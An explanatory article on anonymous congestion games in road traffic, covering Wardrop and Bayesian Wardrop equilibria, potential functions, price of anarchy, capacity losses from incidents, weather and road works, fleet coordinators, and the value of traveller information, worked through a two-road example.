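# Anonymous congestion games with uncertain road conditions: how travellers choose when incidents, weather or road works change the network

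## What is an anonymous congestion game, and how does a disruption enter it?

An anonymous congestion game is a mathematical model of people who share facilities that slow down as more people use them. In the standard case, road traffic, each traveller picks a route, and the travel time on a road depends on how many travellers take it, not on who they are. Transport planners use these games to predict how traffic spreads over a network. The games can also predict how crashes, snowstorms or road works change that spread, provided they include what travellers know about the disruption.

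Suppose a network has just two roads, a motorway and a side road, and ten thousand travellers use it each morning to go from the same suburb to the same city centre. On a normal day the motorway takes 10 + x minutes and the side road takes 15 + 2y minutes, where x and y are the numbers of travellers on each road, in thousands, so x + y = 10. Both travel times are affine costs, meaning that each is a constant (the travel time on an empty road) plus a multiple of the flow.

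### From single players to a continuum

The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced congestion games in 1973, for a finite number of players. Each player chooses a subset (here, a route) of a set of resources (here, roads). The delay on a resource depends only on how many players use it, and a player's total delay is the sum of the delays on the resources they choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can reduce their total delay by switching alone.

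Rosenthal proved that every such game has an equilibrium in which nobody needs to randomise. His proof uses a function that adds up, for each road, the delay with one user, the delay with two users, and so on up to the actual number of users, and then sums these totals over all roads. When a single player switches route, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's own travel time. Every switch that shortens the player's travel time therefore lowers the function, and since there are finitely many ways to assign players to routes, the switching must eventually stop at an assignment where no player can gain by switching alone. Such a function is called a potential function, and its minima are equilibria of the game.

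Suppose the 10 thousand travellers move in ten blocks of a thousand. With seven blocks on the motorway and three on the side road, the side road takes 21 minutes. If one block switches from the side road to the motorway, its trip takes 18 minutes. It saves three minutes, and the potential falls by the same amount, from 155 to 152. With eight blocks now on the motorway, no block can gain by moving. The same is true with nine blocks on the motorway, where the potential is also 152. The model therefore makes two predictions for one network, purely because the blocks are so large.

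A real traveller has a much smaller effect than that. One extra car adds a thousandth of a minute, or 0.06 seconds, to the motorway travel time. Most traffic models treat the game as nonatomic, with so many players that no single one affects congestion. Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan (2025), in the graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis*, call this the continuum assumption and accept odd results such as a flow of 12.5 vehicles. Fractions of a vehicle hardly matter on roads that carry hundreds or thousands of vehicles an hour, and without the assumption the calculations become extremely difficult even for small networks. However, a nonatomic game cannot represent a player large enough to shift traffic alone, such as a haulier who routes a whole fleet.

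### What anonymity assumes and what it leaves out

A game is anonymous if a player's cost depends on the player's own action and on how many others take each action, but not on who those others are. Every vehicle on the motorway counts the same, so the game leaves out cases such as a lorry that takes up more road than a motorcycle, an ambulance that other drivers let through, or a commuter who wants to travel with a particular colleague.

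Travellers in an anonymous game can differ in how much they mind being late or whether they have heard about a crash. The game stays anonymous as long as each traveller cares only about how many people use each road, not which people. This flexibility is useful for studying disruptions, where travellers often differ mainly in what they know.

The definition also assumes that all players have the same actions to choose from, so in a city with many origins and destinations it holds strictly only among travellers who make the same trip. Congestion games further assume that a traveller's time depends only on the traffic on the roads that traveller uses. This is a simplification at junctions without signals, where crossing streams can delay each other.

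### Equilibrium when everyone knows the roads

Boyles and colleagues derive the standard prediction by assuming that each driver wants the route with the least travel time and knows the travel times perfectly. If one of two routes were faster, drivers would move to it and slow it down until the travel times were equal. The resulting flow, in which every used route is at least as fast as every alternative, is called a Wardrop equilibrium, after the transport researcher John Wardrop.

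In the two-road network, both roads must take the same time, so 10 + x = 15 + 2(10 − x). This gives x = 8.33 and y = 1.67, with 18.33 minutes on either road. An unused route may be slower than those in use. In an example from Boyles and colleagues, all 7,000 vehicles choose the same route, even though it then takes 39.2 minutes, because the other would take 50 minutes even if it were empty.

It is fair to assume perfect knowledge for commuters, who make the same trip every day, but not for visitors to a national park (both examples are from the textbook). After a crash, it is a poor assumption for commuters too.

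In a nonatomic game Rosenthal's sum turns into an integral. The economist Martin Beckmann published the resulting potential function with colleagues in 1956. For each road it takes the area under the travel-time curve from zero up to the actual flow:

B = (10x + x²/2) + (15y + y²)

Substituting y = 10 − x leaves 1.5x² − 25x + 250, which is lowest at x = 8.33, the equilibrium found above. The two match because the derivative of B with respect to the flow on a route is that route's travel time, so at the minimum no driver can save time by switching from one used route to another. Boyles and colleagues compare B to potential energy in physics, with travel time as a force that pushes drivers off slow routes the way gravity pulls a ball downhill. Finding an equilibrium therefore becomes a convex minimisation problem, which a computer can solve for networks with tens of thousands of roads. If travel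 times strictly increase with flow, the equilibrium flow on each road is also unique, which removes the choice between eight blocks and nine.

### The system optimum and the price of anarchy

The Beckmann potential B differs from total travel time. At the equilibrium, B is about 145.8, while total travel time is 183.3 thousand minutes. Minimising total travel time gives a different flow, called the system optimum.

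Average travel time is lowest when the two roads have the same marginal cost, which is the total travel time that one more traveller adds. A traveller who joins the motorway spends 10 + x minutes there and adds x minutes in total to the others' journeys, so the marginal cost is 10 + 2x. By the same reasoning, it is 15 + 4y on the side road. At the equilibrium, these come to 26.67 and 21.67 minutes. Moving one traveller to the side road would save five minutes in total, but that traveller would save nothing and so has no reason to move. The marginal costs are equal at x = 7.5 and y = 2.5, where the motorway takes 17.5 minutes, the side road takes 20, and the average is 18.125.

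The price of anarchy is total travel time in the worst equilibrium divided by that in the system optimum. Here it is 183.33/181.25, or about 1.011: letting people choose for themselves costs roughly 1%. With affine costs it can never exceed 4/3, whatever the shape of the network or the number of travellers. The argument, which Boyles and colleagues set out in full, is short:

1. Freeze travel times at their equilibrium values. Everyone is already on a fastest route, so rearranging the traffic into the optimal pattern cannot lower the total at these frozen times.
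2. Frozen times overstate the true cost of the optimal pattern only on roads that carry less traffic in the optimum than in equilibrium. On a road with slope b, equilibrium flow x and optimal flow z, the overstatement is b(x − z)z.
3. That product is largest at z = x/2, where it equals bx²/4, which is at most a quarter of the total time spent on that road in equilibrium.
4. Equilibrium travel time is therefore at most the optimal total plus a quarter of itself, and the ratio is at most 4/3.

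A network of two roads reaches the bound. One road always takes one minute, and the other takes a number of minutes equal to the share of travellers on it. Everyone takes the second road and spends a minute, although an even split would lower the average to 45 seconds. The ratio of these two averages can be larger when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. It can reach about 1.63 for quadratic travel times and about 1.90 for cubic ones, and it has no limit if travel times can go to infinity as a road fills. Real cities seem to be far from these extremes. The textbook cites network studies of Istanbul and Chicago and puts the typical gap at a few percent, though flows on particular roads can differ by more.

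### A network that changes from day to day

The model so far assumes that road conditions are fixed. To include disruptions, modellers add a network state, a random variable that describes the condition of the roads on a given day. The state is drawn before anyone sets out and determines how travel time depends on flow on every road. Travellers start with a prior, the probabilities they assign to the possible states, and some may then receive a signal, a message correlated with the true state. If travellers know the state, Wardrop's condition applies as before, using that day's travel-time functions. Otherwise, it must be restated in terms of expected travel times.

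In *Emergence of Scale-Free Traffic Jams in Highway Networks* (Janicka, Sloothaak and colleagues, 2025), one randomly chosen road in a highway network loses a random fraction of its capacity, and traffic then settles into a new Wardrop equilibrium. Janicka and colleagues argue that congestion usually lowers a road's capacity without making it unusable, whereas earlier studies of spreading jams mostly treated a congested road as out of service. In their model, the diverted traffic can overload other roads, which may then lose capacity too. Going straight to a new equilibrium requires the strong assumption that drivers know which road is affected.

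How a disruption changes a road's travel-time function affects what informed travellers would do. A fixed delay, such as a detour around a short closed stretch, raises the function's constant, so everyone loses the same number of minutes however few people use the road. Lost capacity steepens the slope, so the added delay depends on how many travellers stay. A full closure removes the route from the available choices.

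Suppose the motorway carries its usual 8.33 thousand travellers. Adding 25 minutes to the constant or raising the slope from 1 to 4 would then delay each of them by 25 minutes. With the higher constant, the motorway takes 35 minutes even when empty. The side road takes 35 minutes with all 10 thousand travellers on it, so travellers who knew about the change would all avoid the motorway, as they would if it were closed. With the steeper slope, a nearly empty motorway still takes little more than 10 minutes, so it remains worth using for some.

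Planning models mostly use a curve rather than a straight line. The usual one comes from the US Bureau of Public Roads (BPR):

t = t₀ (1 + 0.15 (x/u)⁴)

Here t₀ is the travel time on the empty road, x the flow and u the capacity. The congestion part of the travel time depends on the fourth power of x/u, so halving the capacity at the same flow multiplies that part by 16. Any prediction therefore needs reasonable estimates of lost capacity.

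### Incidents, weather and road works

The National Academies' *Guidelines for Quantifying Benefits of Traffic Incident Management Strategies* (2022) repeats a 2004 national estimate that incidents cause about 25% of US congestion, bad weather 15% and work zones 10%, or about half in total. The shares vary widely by place. In rural areas, where roads are rarely full, incidents and work zones may account for 80 to 90% of the delay.

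Incidents are sudden, local and usually short. Before setting out, travellers can know at most how often they happen (the prior). *Speed/Capacity for Incidents*, part of a guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, reproduces capacity values from the 2010 *Highway Capacity Manual*, the standard American handbook. Blocking one lane of a three-lane carriageway leaves 49% of capacity, so losing a third of the lanes removes about half the capacity. Wider roads lose a smaller share, and 78% remains when one lane of eight is blocked.

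Knoop, Hoogendoorn and Adams (2009), in *Capacity Reductions at Incidents Sites on Motorways*, measured the loss at 90 incidents on Dutch three-lane motorways. They compared the rate at which vehicles left the queue at each incident with the normal rate for a queue at the same spot. With one or two lanes blocked, each open lane carried 54% of its normal flow. Drivers' behaviour accounts for much of the loss, since flow out of the queue also fell by 31% on the opposite carriageway, where nothing blocked the road but drivers slowed down to look. The sample includes only incidents that caused a queue, and only 7% of incidents caused one on the opposite carriageway. This favours severe cases, but the researchers found that the resulting bias was negligible for blocked lanes and around five percentage points for the rest.

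By contrast, the National Academies report a study of 19 incidents in Dallas and Northern Virginia that found somewhat smaller capacity losses than the manual's. They suggest that urban drivers have become more aggressive since the Houston research of around 1970, on which the common rules of thumb are based. *Incident Capacity Reduction on Four-lane Freeways Using Real World Data* reports that four-lane freeways in Maryland and Northern Virginia kept 70% of their capacity with one lane blocked, compared with 58% in the manual.

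| Share of capacity left on three lanes | 2010 manual | Dallas and Northern Virginia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident on the shoulder | 83% | – | 72%* |
| One lane blocked | 49% | 55% | 36% |
| Two lanes blocked | 17% | 24% | 18% |

*Includes vehicles that had broken down on the shoulder.

Weather affects the game differently from a crash. Forecasts give travellers an imperfect signal hours or days ahead. Rain falls on the side road as well as the motorway, so switching routes may bring little relief. Some people also stay at home, which reduces the number of players. FHWA's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* puts the drop in traffic on main urban roads at 15 to 30%, depending on the conditions and the time of day. For freeway capacity, it lists losses of 4 to 11% in light rain, 10 to 30% in heavy rain, 12 to 27% in heavy snow and 12% in poor visibility. These ranges are wide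 partly because the underlying studies define heavy rain differently. One study in FHWA's *Empirical Studies on Traffic Flow in Inclement Weather* found a loss of 14 to 15% in heavy rain and hardly any in light rain. Bad weather also slows drivers on empty roads, by up to 17% in heavy rain and 64% in snow, so it raises the constant as well as the slope.

Travellers can know more about road works than about any other disruption. The authorities announce them, and long-term works, which the US defines as lasting more than three days, may go on for months or years, so travellers have plenty of time to learn how the works affect their trip. FHWA's *Speed/Capacity for Work Zones* puts the capacity of each open lane at 68 to 77% of normal, or 60 to 67% by a second set of estimates. If works close one lane of three, the two open lanes together keep about 43 to 47% of the original capacity. That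 is close to the manual's figure for a crash that blocks one lane, and above the Dutch one. Knoop and colleagues suggest that works might do less harm than a crash because the lanes have proper markings and because drivers get used to a work zone but never to an incident.

### The two-road example in full

The example has two network states. In the incident state, the motorway's slope rises from 1 to 4 and nothing else changes.

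| Network state | Probability | Motorway (minutes) | Side road (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.8 | 10 + x | 15 + 2y |
| Incident | 0.2 | 10 + 4x | 15 + 2y |

This is a pure loss of capacity. If the slope of an affine cost is inversely proportional to capacity, a slope four times as steep means that a quarter of the capacity is left, a loss between those caused by blocking one and two lanes out of three. The BPR curve is far more sensitive. A 29% loss of capacity quadruples its congestion delay, and an incident on the hard shoulder caused nearly that large a loss in the Dutch data.

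A model with a single travel time per road describes a whole period, such as a three-hour morning peak. A crash that halves capacity for one of those hours removes only about a sixth of the capacity over the full period, so the example fits a serious incident that lasts most of the peak. Its probability of 0.2, about one working day a week, was chosen for easy arithmetic, and the rate on a real motorway could be quite different. The example also assumes that the chance of an incident does not depend on how many people take the motorway. All 10 thousand people travel in either state, an assumption that suits a crash better than a snowstorm.

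## What counts as an equilibrium when the network state is uncertain?

Travellers who do not know whether there has been an incident can only compare expected travel times, which depend on what each of them has heard. A definition of equilibrium under uncertainty therefore has to start by specifying what each traveller learns and when.

### The order of events

Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar (2018), in *Value of Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, model travellers who subscribe to different traffic information services. Each day follows the same sequence:

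1. Chance picks the network state according to the prior.
2. Each service sends its subscribers a signal, which may be wrong.
3. Travellers update the prior by Bayes' rule and choose a route.
4. Their choices add up to flows, and the flows and the state together determine the travel times.

Travellers know the prior and how often each signal occurs in each state, but not which signals subscribers to other services have received. The signals can be correlated, and one service may be more accurate than another in some states and less accurate in others.

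Suppose everyone in the two-road example passes a warning sign before choosing a road. The sign lights up on 80% of incident days and, by mistake, on 5% of normal days. Over 100 days, 20 of which have an incident, it lights up on 16 incident days and 4 normal days. A lit sign therefore raises the probability of an incident from 0.2 to 0.8. The sign stays dark on the other 80 days, 4 of which have an incident, so a dark sign lowers the probability to 0.05.

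### Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium

Let T_r be the travel time on route r. The travellers' choices form a Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium if the following holds for every signal m and every route r that travellers with that signal use:

E[T_r | m] ≤ E[T_r′ | m] for every alternative route r′

The expected travel time on a route depends on two unknowns, the network state and the signals that other travellers received, because those signals determine where the others go. With a public signal, only the state is unknown, since everyone has heard the same thing. A traveller who learns of a crash from a private signal must also estimate how many others know of it and will take the side road. The equilibrium condition compares routes only by average time, so it does not describe travellers who would accept a longer average time for a more reliable trip.

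With the warning sign, the calculation is the same as for a known state, except that the motorway's slope is an average. If travellers think an incident has probability q, the expected slope is s = 1 + 3q. Setting 10 + sx equal to 15 + 2(10 − x) gives x = 25/(2 + s).

| What travellers know | Probability of an incident | Motorway (thousands) | Side road (thousands) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the prior | 0.2 | 6.94 | 3.06 |
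| The sign is dark | 0.05 | 7.94 | 2.06 |
| The sign is lit | 0.8 | 4.63 | 5.37 |
| The state is normal | 0 | 8.33 | 1.67 |
| There is an incident | 1 | 4.17 | 5.83 |

The top row and the bottom two rows are the extreme cases, and Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and Como (2025), in *On Optimality of Private Information in Bayesian Routing Games*, write both as public signals. If everyone receives the same message whatever the state, beliefs stay at the prior and the flow cannot vary with the state. If the message reveals the state, the equilibrium condition reduces to Wardrop's in each state separately. Most real signals, like the sign, fall between these extremes.

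When travellers have no information about the network state, the equilibrium is an ordinary Wardrop equilibrium in which each road has its expected travel-time function, as *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) sets out. This means averaging the travel-time function over the possible states, rather than putting the average capacity into it. Suppose a road follows the BPR curve and has a 0.2 probability of an incident that halves its capacity. At a given flow, the congestion delay is 16 times normal on incident days, so the average delay is 0.8 + 0.2 × 16 = 4 times normal. Putting the average capacity, 90% of normal, into the curve would give a factor of only about 1.5.

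### The expected potential

Beckmann's function carries over to uncertain states. Its value now varies with the state and the signals, and the expected potential Φ is its average over both:

Φ = E[ Σ_e ∫₀^(f_e) t_e(z, θ) dz ]

Here e indexes the roads, f_e is the flow on road e, θ is the network state, and t_e(z, θ) is the travel time on road e when its flow is z and the state is θ.

As with Beckmann's original function, the minimum of Φ is an equilibrium, but in expected travel times. Adding a small number of travellers with signal m to route r changes traffic only on days when that signal occurs, so the derivative of Φ with respect to this flow is P(m) × E[T_r | m], the probability of the signal times the expected travel time given the signal. P(m) is the same for every route, so at the minimum, travellers with signal m cannot expect a shorter trip by switching routes. Wu and colleagues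 call Φ a weighted potential, with P(m) as the weight.

With no information, the two-road example gives

Φ = 0.8(10x + x²/2) + 0.2(10x + 2x²) + 15y + y² = 1.8x² − 25x + 250,

which is lowest at x = 6.94. With full information, travellers can choose a different motorway flow in each state, x_N on normal days and x_I during incidents:

Φ = 0.8(1.5x_N² − 25x_N + 250) + 0.2(3x_I² − 25x_I + 250)

The two parts have their minima at 8.33 and 4.17. If we require x_N = x_I, this function becomes the one for no information again. Not knowing the state therefore constrains the flows, and better public information loosens that constraint. The minimum of Φ falls from 163.2 with no information to 159.1 with the sign and 156.3 with full information. Φ is not total travel time, so this fall does not prove that travellers save time.

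An equilibrium exists because Φ is continuous on a closed and bounded set, and so has a minimum. Uniqueness requires travel times that strictly increase with flow, which make Φ strictly convex in the road flows. If two equilibria had different flows on some road, a flow halfway between them would also be feasible and would have a lower Φ than either, which is impossible because both are minima. Wu and colleagues prove the result for any network, any finite number of information services and any correlation between their signals. Ambrogio and colleagues prove that the flow is also unique when the state can take infinitely many values, provided that travel times are convex as well.

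The equilibrium flow on each road is unique, but the mix of informed and uninformed travellers in it may not be. Suppose that half the travellers know the state and the other half know only the prior. In one equilibrium, 4.17 thousand of the uninformed take the motorway every day, 4.17 thousand of the informed join them on normal days, and all the informed avoid it during an incident. In another, only 3.33 thousand of the uninformed take the motorway, all 5 thousand of the informed use it on normal days, and 0.83 thousand of them stay on it during an incident. In both, the motorway carries 8.33 thousand travellers on normal days and 4.17 thousand during incidents. Congestion forecasts are therefore the same in both equilibria, but the model gives no single prediction of how the users of a particular navigation app will respond to a warning.

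The argument also assumes that travellers share a prior. If they disagree about how often incidents happen, they expect different travel times on the same road even when they have received the same signal. A single average over states then cannot represent every traveller's expectations, and the potential function may not exist.

### Equilibria defined by obedience

A Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium requires a full list of signals and their probabilities. Researchers rarely have one, because some travellers check an app, some hear the radio and some talk to a neighbour. In *Convergence and Correlation in Large Games*, Koessler, Scarsini and Tomala (2023) define equilibria that don't require this list. They imagine a mediator who knows the state and privately recommends a route to each traveller, and they ask which patterns of recommendations travellers would want to follow.

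In a Bayes deterministic Wardrop equilibrium, the mediator assigns one flow to each state. The assignment must satisfy obedience, which means that for every pair of routes a and b

Σ_θ p(θ) f_a(θ) [T_a(θ) − T_b(θ)] ≤ 0,

where p(θ) is the prior probability of state θ and f_a(θ) is the number of travellers told to take route a in that state. The recommendation is itself a signal. A traveller told to take route a should think a state more likely if the mediator sends many people to a in that state, and the weight p(θ) f_a(θ) accounts for this.

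Suppose the mediator randomly picks 8,000 travellers to send to the motorway on normal days and 5,000 during incidents. On normal days the motorway takes 18 minutes and the side road takes 19. During an incident the motorway takes 30 minutes and the side road takes 25.

| Recommendation | Probability of an incident, given the recommendation | Expected time if the traveller obeys | Expected time if the traveller switches |
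|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 13.5% | 19.6 minutes | 19.8 minutes |
| Side road | 38.5% | 21.3 minutes | 22.6 minutes |

Everyone prefers to follow their recommendation, even though neither flow is a Wardrop equilibrium for its own state. If travellers knew about an incident, those on the motorway would want to switch to the side road, which is five minutes faster. Ambrogio and colleagues show that if signals reach a fixed share of travellers in each state, the resulting equilibrium flow can also be produced by recommendations that travellers prefer to follow. An operator deciding what to tell travellers can therefore consider only recommendations of this kind.

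In a Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium, the mediator may also randomise between flows within a state. The obedience condition then averages over these flows as well as over states. The warning sign leads to such an equilibrium. On an incident day, the motorway carries 4.63 thousand travellers with probability 0.8, when the sign works, and 7.94 thousand with probability 0.2, when it fails. Both types of equilibrium always exist, since a mediator can recommend a Wardrop equilibrium in every state.

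Randomising in this way does not change travel times in a congestion game with a known state. Koessler and colleagues prove that every correlated equilibrium of such a game is a lottery over Wardrop equilibria, which all have the same travel times. Their proof uses the convexity of the potential. If a lottery over flows had a higher average potential than the minimum, some travellers could cut their average time by ignoring the mediator and always taking one particular route, so the lottery would not be an equilibrium.

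The result can fail without a convex potential, as in the standard El Farol bar example. Staying at home costs 1, and going out is unpleasant if the bar is too empty or too full. Every Wardrop equilibrium has an average cost of 1. A mediator who keeps everyone at home with probability 1/3, and otherwise sends a random half to the bar, lowers the average to 2/3. Roads do not normally work this way, because no driver wants more traffic.

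The result also fails when the state is uncertain, even if the potential is convex in each state. In a road version of an example from Koessler and colleagues, a short cut adds nothing to the journey in a good state and an hour in a bad one. The usual road always adds 20 minutes, the states are equally likely, and there is no congestion. The mediator recommends the short cut to everyone in the good state. In the bad state, the mediator tosses a coin to decide whether to recommend the short cut or the usual road to everyone. A traveller told to take the short cut then faces a bad state with probability 1/3, so the expected loss is 20 minutes, the same as on the usual road, and the traveller has no reason to disobey. If the mediator always recommended the short cut, the expected loss would be 30 minutes and nobody would follow the advice. The lottery is therefore a correlated equilibrium but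 not a mixture of deterministic equilibria, because one of the pairs of flows it includes, everyone on the short cut in both states, is not an equilibrium on its own.

### From many small players to a continuum

These definitions assume a continuum of travellers, while real roads carry a finite number. Koessler and colleagues justify the assumption by taking games with finitely many players, each with some weight in the traffic, and letting the largest weight shrink to zero. They start from Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris's Bayes correlated equilibrium, which covers every outcome that some set of signals could produce in a finite game.

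As the players become smaller, any limit of these equilibria is a Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium. In the finite game, a player who disobeys a recommendation slightly changes the flow, and therefore the travel time, on the road they switch to. If travel times are continuous, this effect vanishes as the player's weight goes to zero, and the finite obedience condition becomes the one for a continuum of players.

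If players receive their recommendations independently, given the state, the limit is a Bayes deterministic Wardrop equilibrium, because the law of large numbers removes the randomness in the flow. When each of 10,000 travellers receives advice to take the motorway with probability 0.8, the number who take it has a standard deviation of 40. On a normal day, a deviation of that size changes the motorway's travel time by about 2.4 seconds. With ten blocks of a thousand travellers, as in Rosenthal's version of the example, the standard deviation would be 1,265 travellers, which would change the travel time by more than a minute.

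The converse holds only approximately. For any Bayes correlated Wardrop equilibrium, there are finite games with outcomes close to it in which no player can gain more than a small amount by disobeying. This amount goes to zero as the size of each player shrinks to zero. The theorem does not guarantee an exact equilibrium nearby. An approximate equilibrium is good enough for commuters, who are unlikely to change route to save a fraction of a second.

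Models with a finite number of players have mostly dealt with other kinds of uncertainty. In *Selfish Routing with Incomplete Information*, Gairing, Monien and Tiemann (2006) assume that players know the network but not how much traffic the others will send. With linear costs, they find a potential function and use it to prove that an equilibrium exists in which no player randomises.

In one example from Gairing and colleagues, the delay on a link is its traffic divided by its capacity, and the two links have capacities of 1 and 5. One player always sends 10 units of traffic and uses the larger link. The other sends 1 or 5 units with equal probability. The second player sends the small load on the small link, where the delay is 1 instead of 2.2, and the large load on the large link, where it is 3 instead of 5. The choice depends on the size of the player's own load, which a continuum model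 leaves out. Gairing and colleagues also find that a game can have several equilibria in which every player randomises over all links.

Georgiou, Pavlides and Philippou, in *Network Uncertainty in Selfish Routing*, reverse these assumptions. Their players know each other's traffic but hold different private beliefs about link capacities. An equilibrium in which no player randomises exists if there are only two links or if all players send equal amounts of traffic, but the paper leaves the general case open. Without a shared prior, there is no objective expected delay, so the researchers measure social cost by the delays that the players themselves expect, although these may contradict one another.

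### Where anonymity ends: a fleet with one coordinator

A delivery company or a ride-hailing service may route thousands of vehicles at once. *Bayesian Equilibria of Heterogeneous Non-Atomic Routing Games with Private Information* (Ambrogio, Cianfanelli and colleagues, 2026) adds such a fleet, routed by a coordinator, to a continuum of independent drivers. The coordinator and the drivers share a prior but may receive different signals. The coordinator minimises the fleet's expected total travel time, and the drivers satisfy the condition for a Bayesian Wardrop equilibrium given the fleet's routes.

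Travel times still depend only on the total flow, but it now matters who controls a vehicle. An independent driver compares the travel times t of the available routes. For a coordinator with X vehicles on a road, one more vehicle adds t + Xt′ to the fleet's total travel time, where t′ is the increase in travel time per extra vehicle. The coordinator counts the delay Xt′ that the new vehicle causes to the rest of the fleet, but ignores the delay to everyone else.

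Ambrogio and colleagues illustrate this with two parallel links whose travel times are 4f₁ + W and 8f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the flows. The state W is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 3/4. The fleet makes up one unit of traffic, and the independent drivers together make up another. The coordinator has no information about W beyond these probabilities. Each independent driver receives message 1 or message 2, and message 1 goes to half of them when W = 0 and to two thirds when W = 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that W = 1 is 4/5 after message 1 and 2/3 after message 2.

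The unknowns are the shares that take link 1: α of the fleet, β of the drivers with message 1 and γ of those with message 2. The paper solves three linear equations, but a shorter route leads to the same answer:

1. Suppose that drivers with either message use both links. The links must then have the same expected time after each message. Let D₀ and D₁ be the time on link 1 minus the time on link 2 when W is 0 and 1. Message 1 requires D₀/5 + 4D₁/5 = 0, and message 2 requires D₀/3 + 2D₁/3 = 0. Both hold only if D₀ = D₁ = 0, so the links take equally long in each state, although nobody knows the state.
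2. Setting 4f₁ + W = 8(2 − f₁) gives f₁ = 4/3 when W = 0 and f₁ = 5/4 when W = 1. Travel times are 16/3 and 6.
3. Since the links take equally long, the coordinator only has to balance the delays that fleet vehicles cause each other. This means 4α = 8(1 − α), so α = 2/3.
4. Independent drivers supply the rest of the flow on link 1, which is 2/3 when W = 0 and 7/12 when W = 1. Hence (β + γ)/2 = 2/3 and (2β + γ)/3 = 7/12, which gives β = 5/12 and γ = 11/12.

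Drivers with message 1 think the extra delay on link 1 is more likely, and fewer of them use that link. The fleet has no effect on travel times here. If its vehicles were independent and equally uninformed, the flows would still be 4/3 and 5/4, because the other drivers offset whatever the fleet does. The coordinator determines only how many of the vehicles on each link belong to the fleet.

Independent drivers can offset a fleet only if it is small enough. In the main two-road example, suppose everyone knows the state is normal and one coordinator controls F thousand of the 10 thousand vehicles. As long as the two roads take equally long, the coordinator puts a third of the fleet on the side road, because each vehicle adds twice as much delay there as on the motorway. For every fleet vehicle that moves to the side road, an independent driver switches to the motorway, so the total flows stay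 at 8.33 thousand on the motorway and 1.67 thousand on the side road. At F = 5, no independent drivers remain on the side road. A larger fleet therefore changes the total flows, and the side road carries (5 + F)/6 thousand vehicles.

| Fleet size (thousands) | Side-road flow (thousands) | Average time, fleet | Average time, independent drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.67 | 18.33 minutes | 18.33 minutes |
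| 8 | 2.17 | 18.24 minutes | 17.83 minutes |
| 10 | 2.50 | 18.13 minutes | – |

A fleet of 10 thousand vehicles contains all the traffic, so its coordinator chooses the system optimum. With 8 thousand vehicles, the coordinator saves the fleet about 6 seconds per trip, while the 2 thousand independent drivers save 30 seconds each because they all use the emptier motorway. The size at which a fleet starts to matter also depends on what people know. If nobody knows the state, that size is about 6.9 thousand vehicles, based on the same calculation with the expected slope of 1.6.

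### Existence and uniqueness with a fleet

Ambrogio and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists whenever travel times are convex in the flow. They replace the independent drivers with one imaginary player who minimises the expected potential, taking the fleet's flows as given. The model becomes a game between this player and the coordinator. Each minimises a convex function over a closed, bounded and convex set, and a theorem by Gérard Debreu guarantees that such a game has an equilibrium.

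The result depends on the coordinator's goal. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) considers a malicious fleet whose coordinator tries to maximise the travel time of human drivers on two identical routes. The coordinator does the most harm by putting the whole fleet on the route with more human drivers, but the human drivers then move to the other route and the coordinator wants to follow them. No fixed assignment is stable, and the coordinator does best by switching at random, which makes travel times swing widely.

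For uniqueness, Ambrogio and colleagues assume that travel times are strictly increasing and convex and that, for every road, state and possible flow,

2t′(f) > X t″(f),

where f is the total flow on the road, X is the fleet's part of it, and t′ and t″ are the first and second derivatives of travel time. The inequality limits how sharply a road's travel-time curve can bend where the fleet has many vehicles. Affine costs always satisfy it, because t″ = 0. This rules out any further equilibrium in the example with two links, where the calculation assumed that drivers with both messages use both links.

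Now take a travel time of the form a + bf^k with k above 1. On a road with some traffic, the inequality becomes

X/f < 2/(k − 1).

The fleet's share of the traffic, X/f, is at most 1, so any exponent below 3 satisfies the condition. With k = 3, the condition fails on a road that carries only fleet vehicles. With k = 4, the exponent in the BPR curve, the fleet's share must stay below two thirds. The theorem requires the inequality at every possible flow, including one that puts the whole fleet on a road with no other traffic, so it does not cover the BPR curve, which planners use most. The strict inequality also fails at zero flow, where t′ = 0 for all these functions. For exponents below 3, adding a small linear term to the travel time fixes this.

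The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the equilibrium may still be unique when it fails. Results on games between several fleets, without independent drivers or an uncertain state, suggest that the layout of the network matters as much as the exponent. Harks (2026), in *Uniqueness, Proximity, and Scaling in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games*, proves uniqueness for a family of games that includes parallel roads, given smooth, strictly increasing and convex travel times. This covers travel times with a fourth power. Harks notes that general networks can have several equilibria even if all fleets face the same travel times. *Equilibrium Computation in Atomic Splittable Routing Games with Convex Cost Functions* (2018) lists cases where the equilibrium is unique, including polynomial travel times of degree three or less.

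Uniqueness is also stronger here than with independent drivers alone, since it fixes the fleet's flow on each road as well as the total flow. This is because the coordinator cares about the fleet's own delays. By contrast, *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* (2026) models autonomous vehicles that consider the delay they impose on everyone. On two identical roads, any even split of the total traffic is then an equilibrium, however many vehicles on each road are autonomous. A coordinator who counted only the fleet's delays would divide the fleet equally between them.

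## What is lost if nobody knows of the disruption, and gained if everybody does?

In the two-road example, telling everyone about incidents cuts the average trip from 21.11 minutes to 20.00. The whole gain comes from incident days. On normal days, informed travellers are slightly slower on average than uninformed ones.

| Average trip (minutes) | Normal day | Incident day | All days |
|---|---|---|---|
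| No information | 18.22 | 32.69 | 21.11 |
| Full information | 18.33 | 26.67 | 20.00 |
| System optimum | 18.13 | 26.56 | 19.81 |

When travellers know only the prior probability of an incident, 6.94 thousand vehicles take the motorway every day. During an incident, the motorway takes 37.8 minutes and the side road 21.1. If everyone knows about the incident, 2.78 thousand vehicles switch to the side road, both roads take 26.67 minutes, and the average trip is six minutes shorter.

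On a normal day the motorway is clear, but fear of an incident keeps 1.39 thousand travellers off it. If everyone knows it is clear, 8.33 thousand take it, more than the 7.5 thousand in the system optimum, and the average trip is about seven seconds longer. Travellers who would have used the motorway anyway lose 1.4 minutes each, while those who would otherwise have taken the side road save 2.8 minutes.

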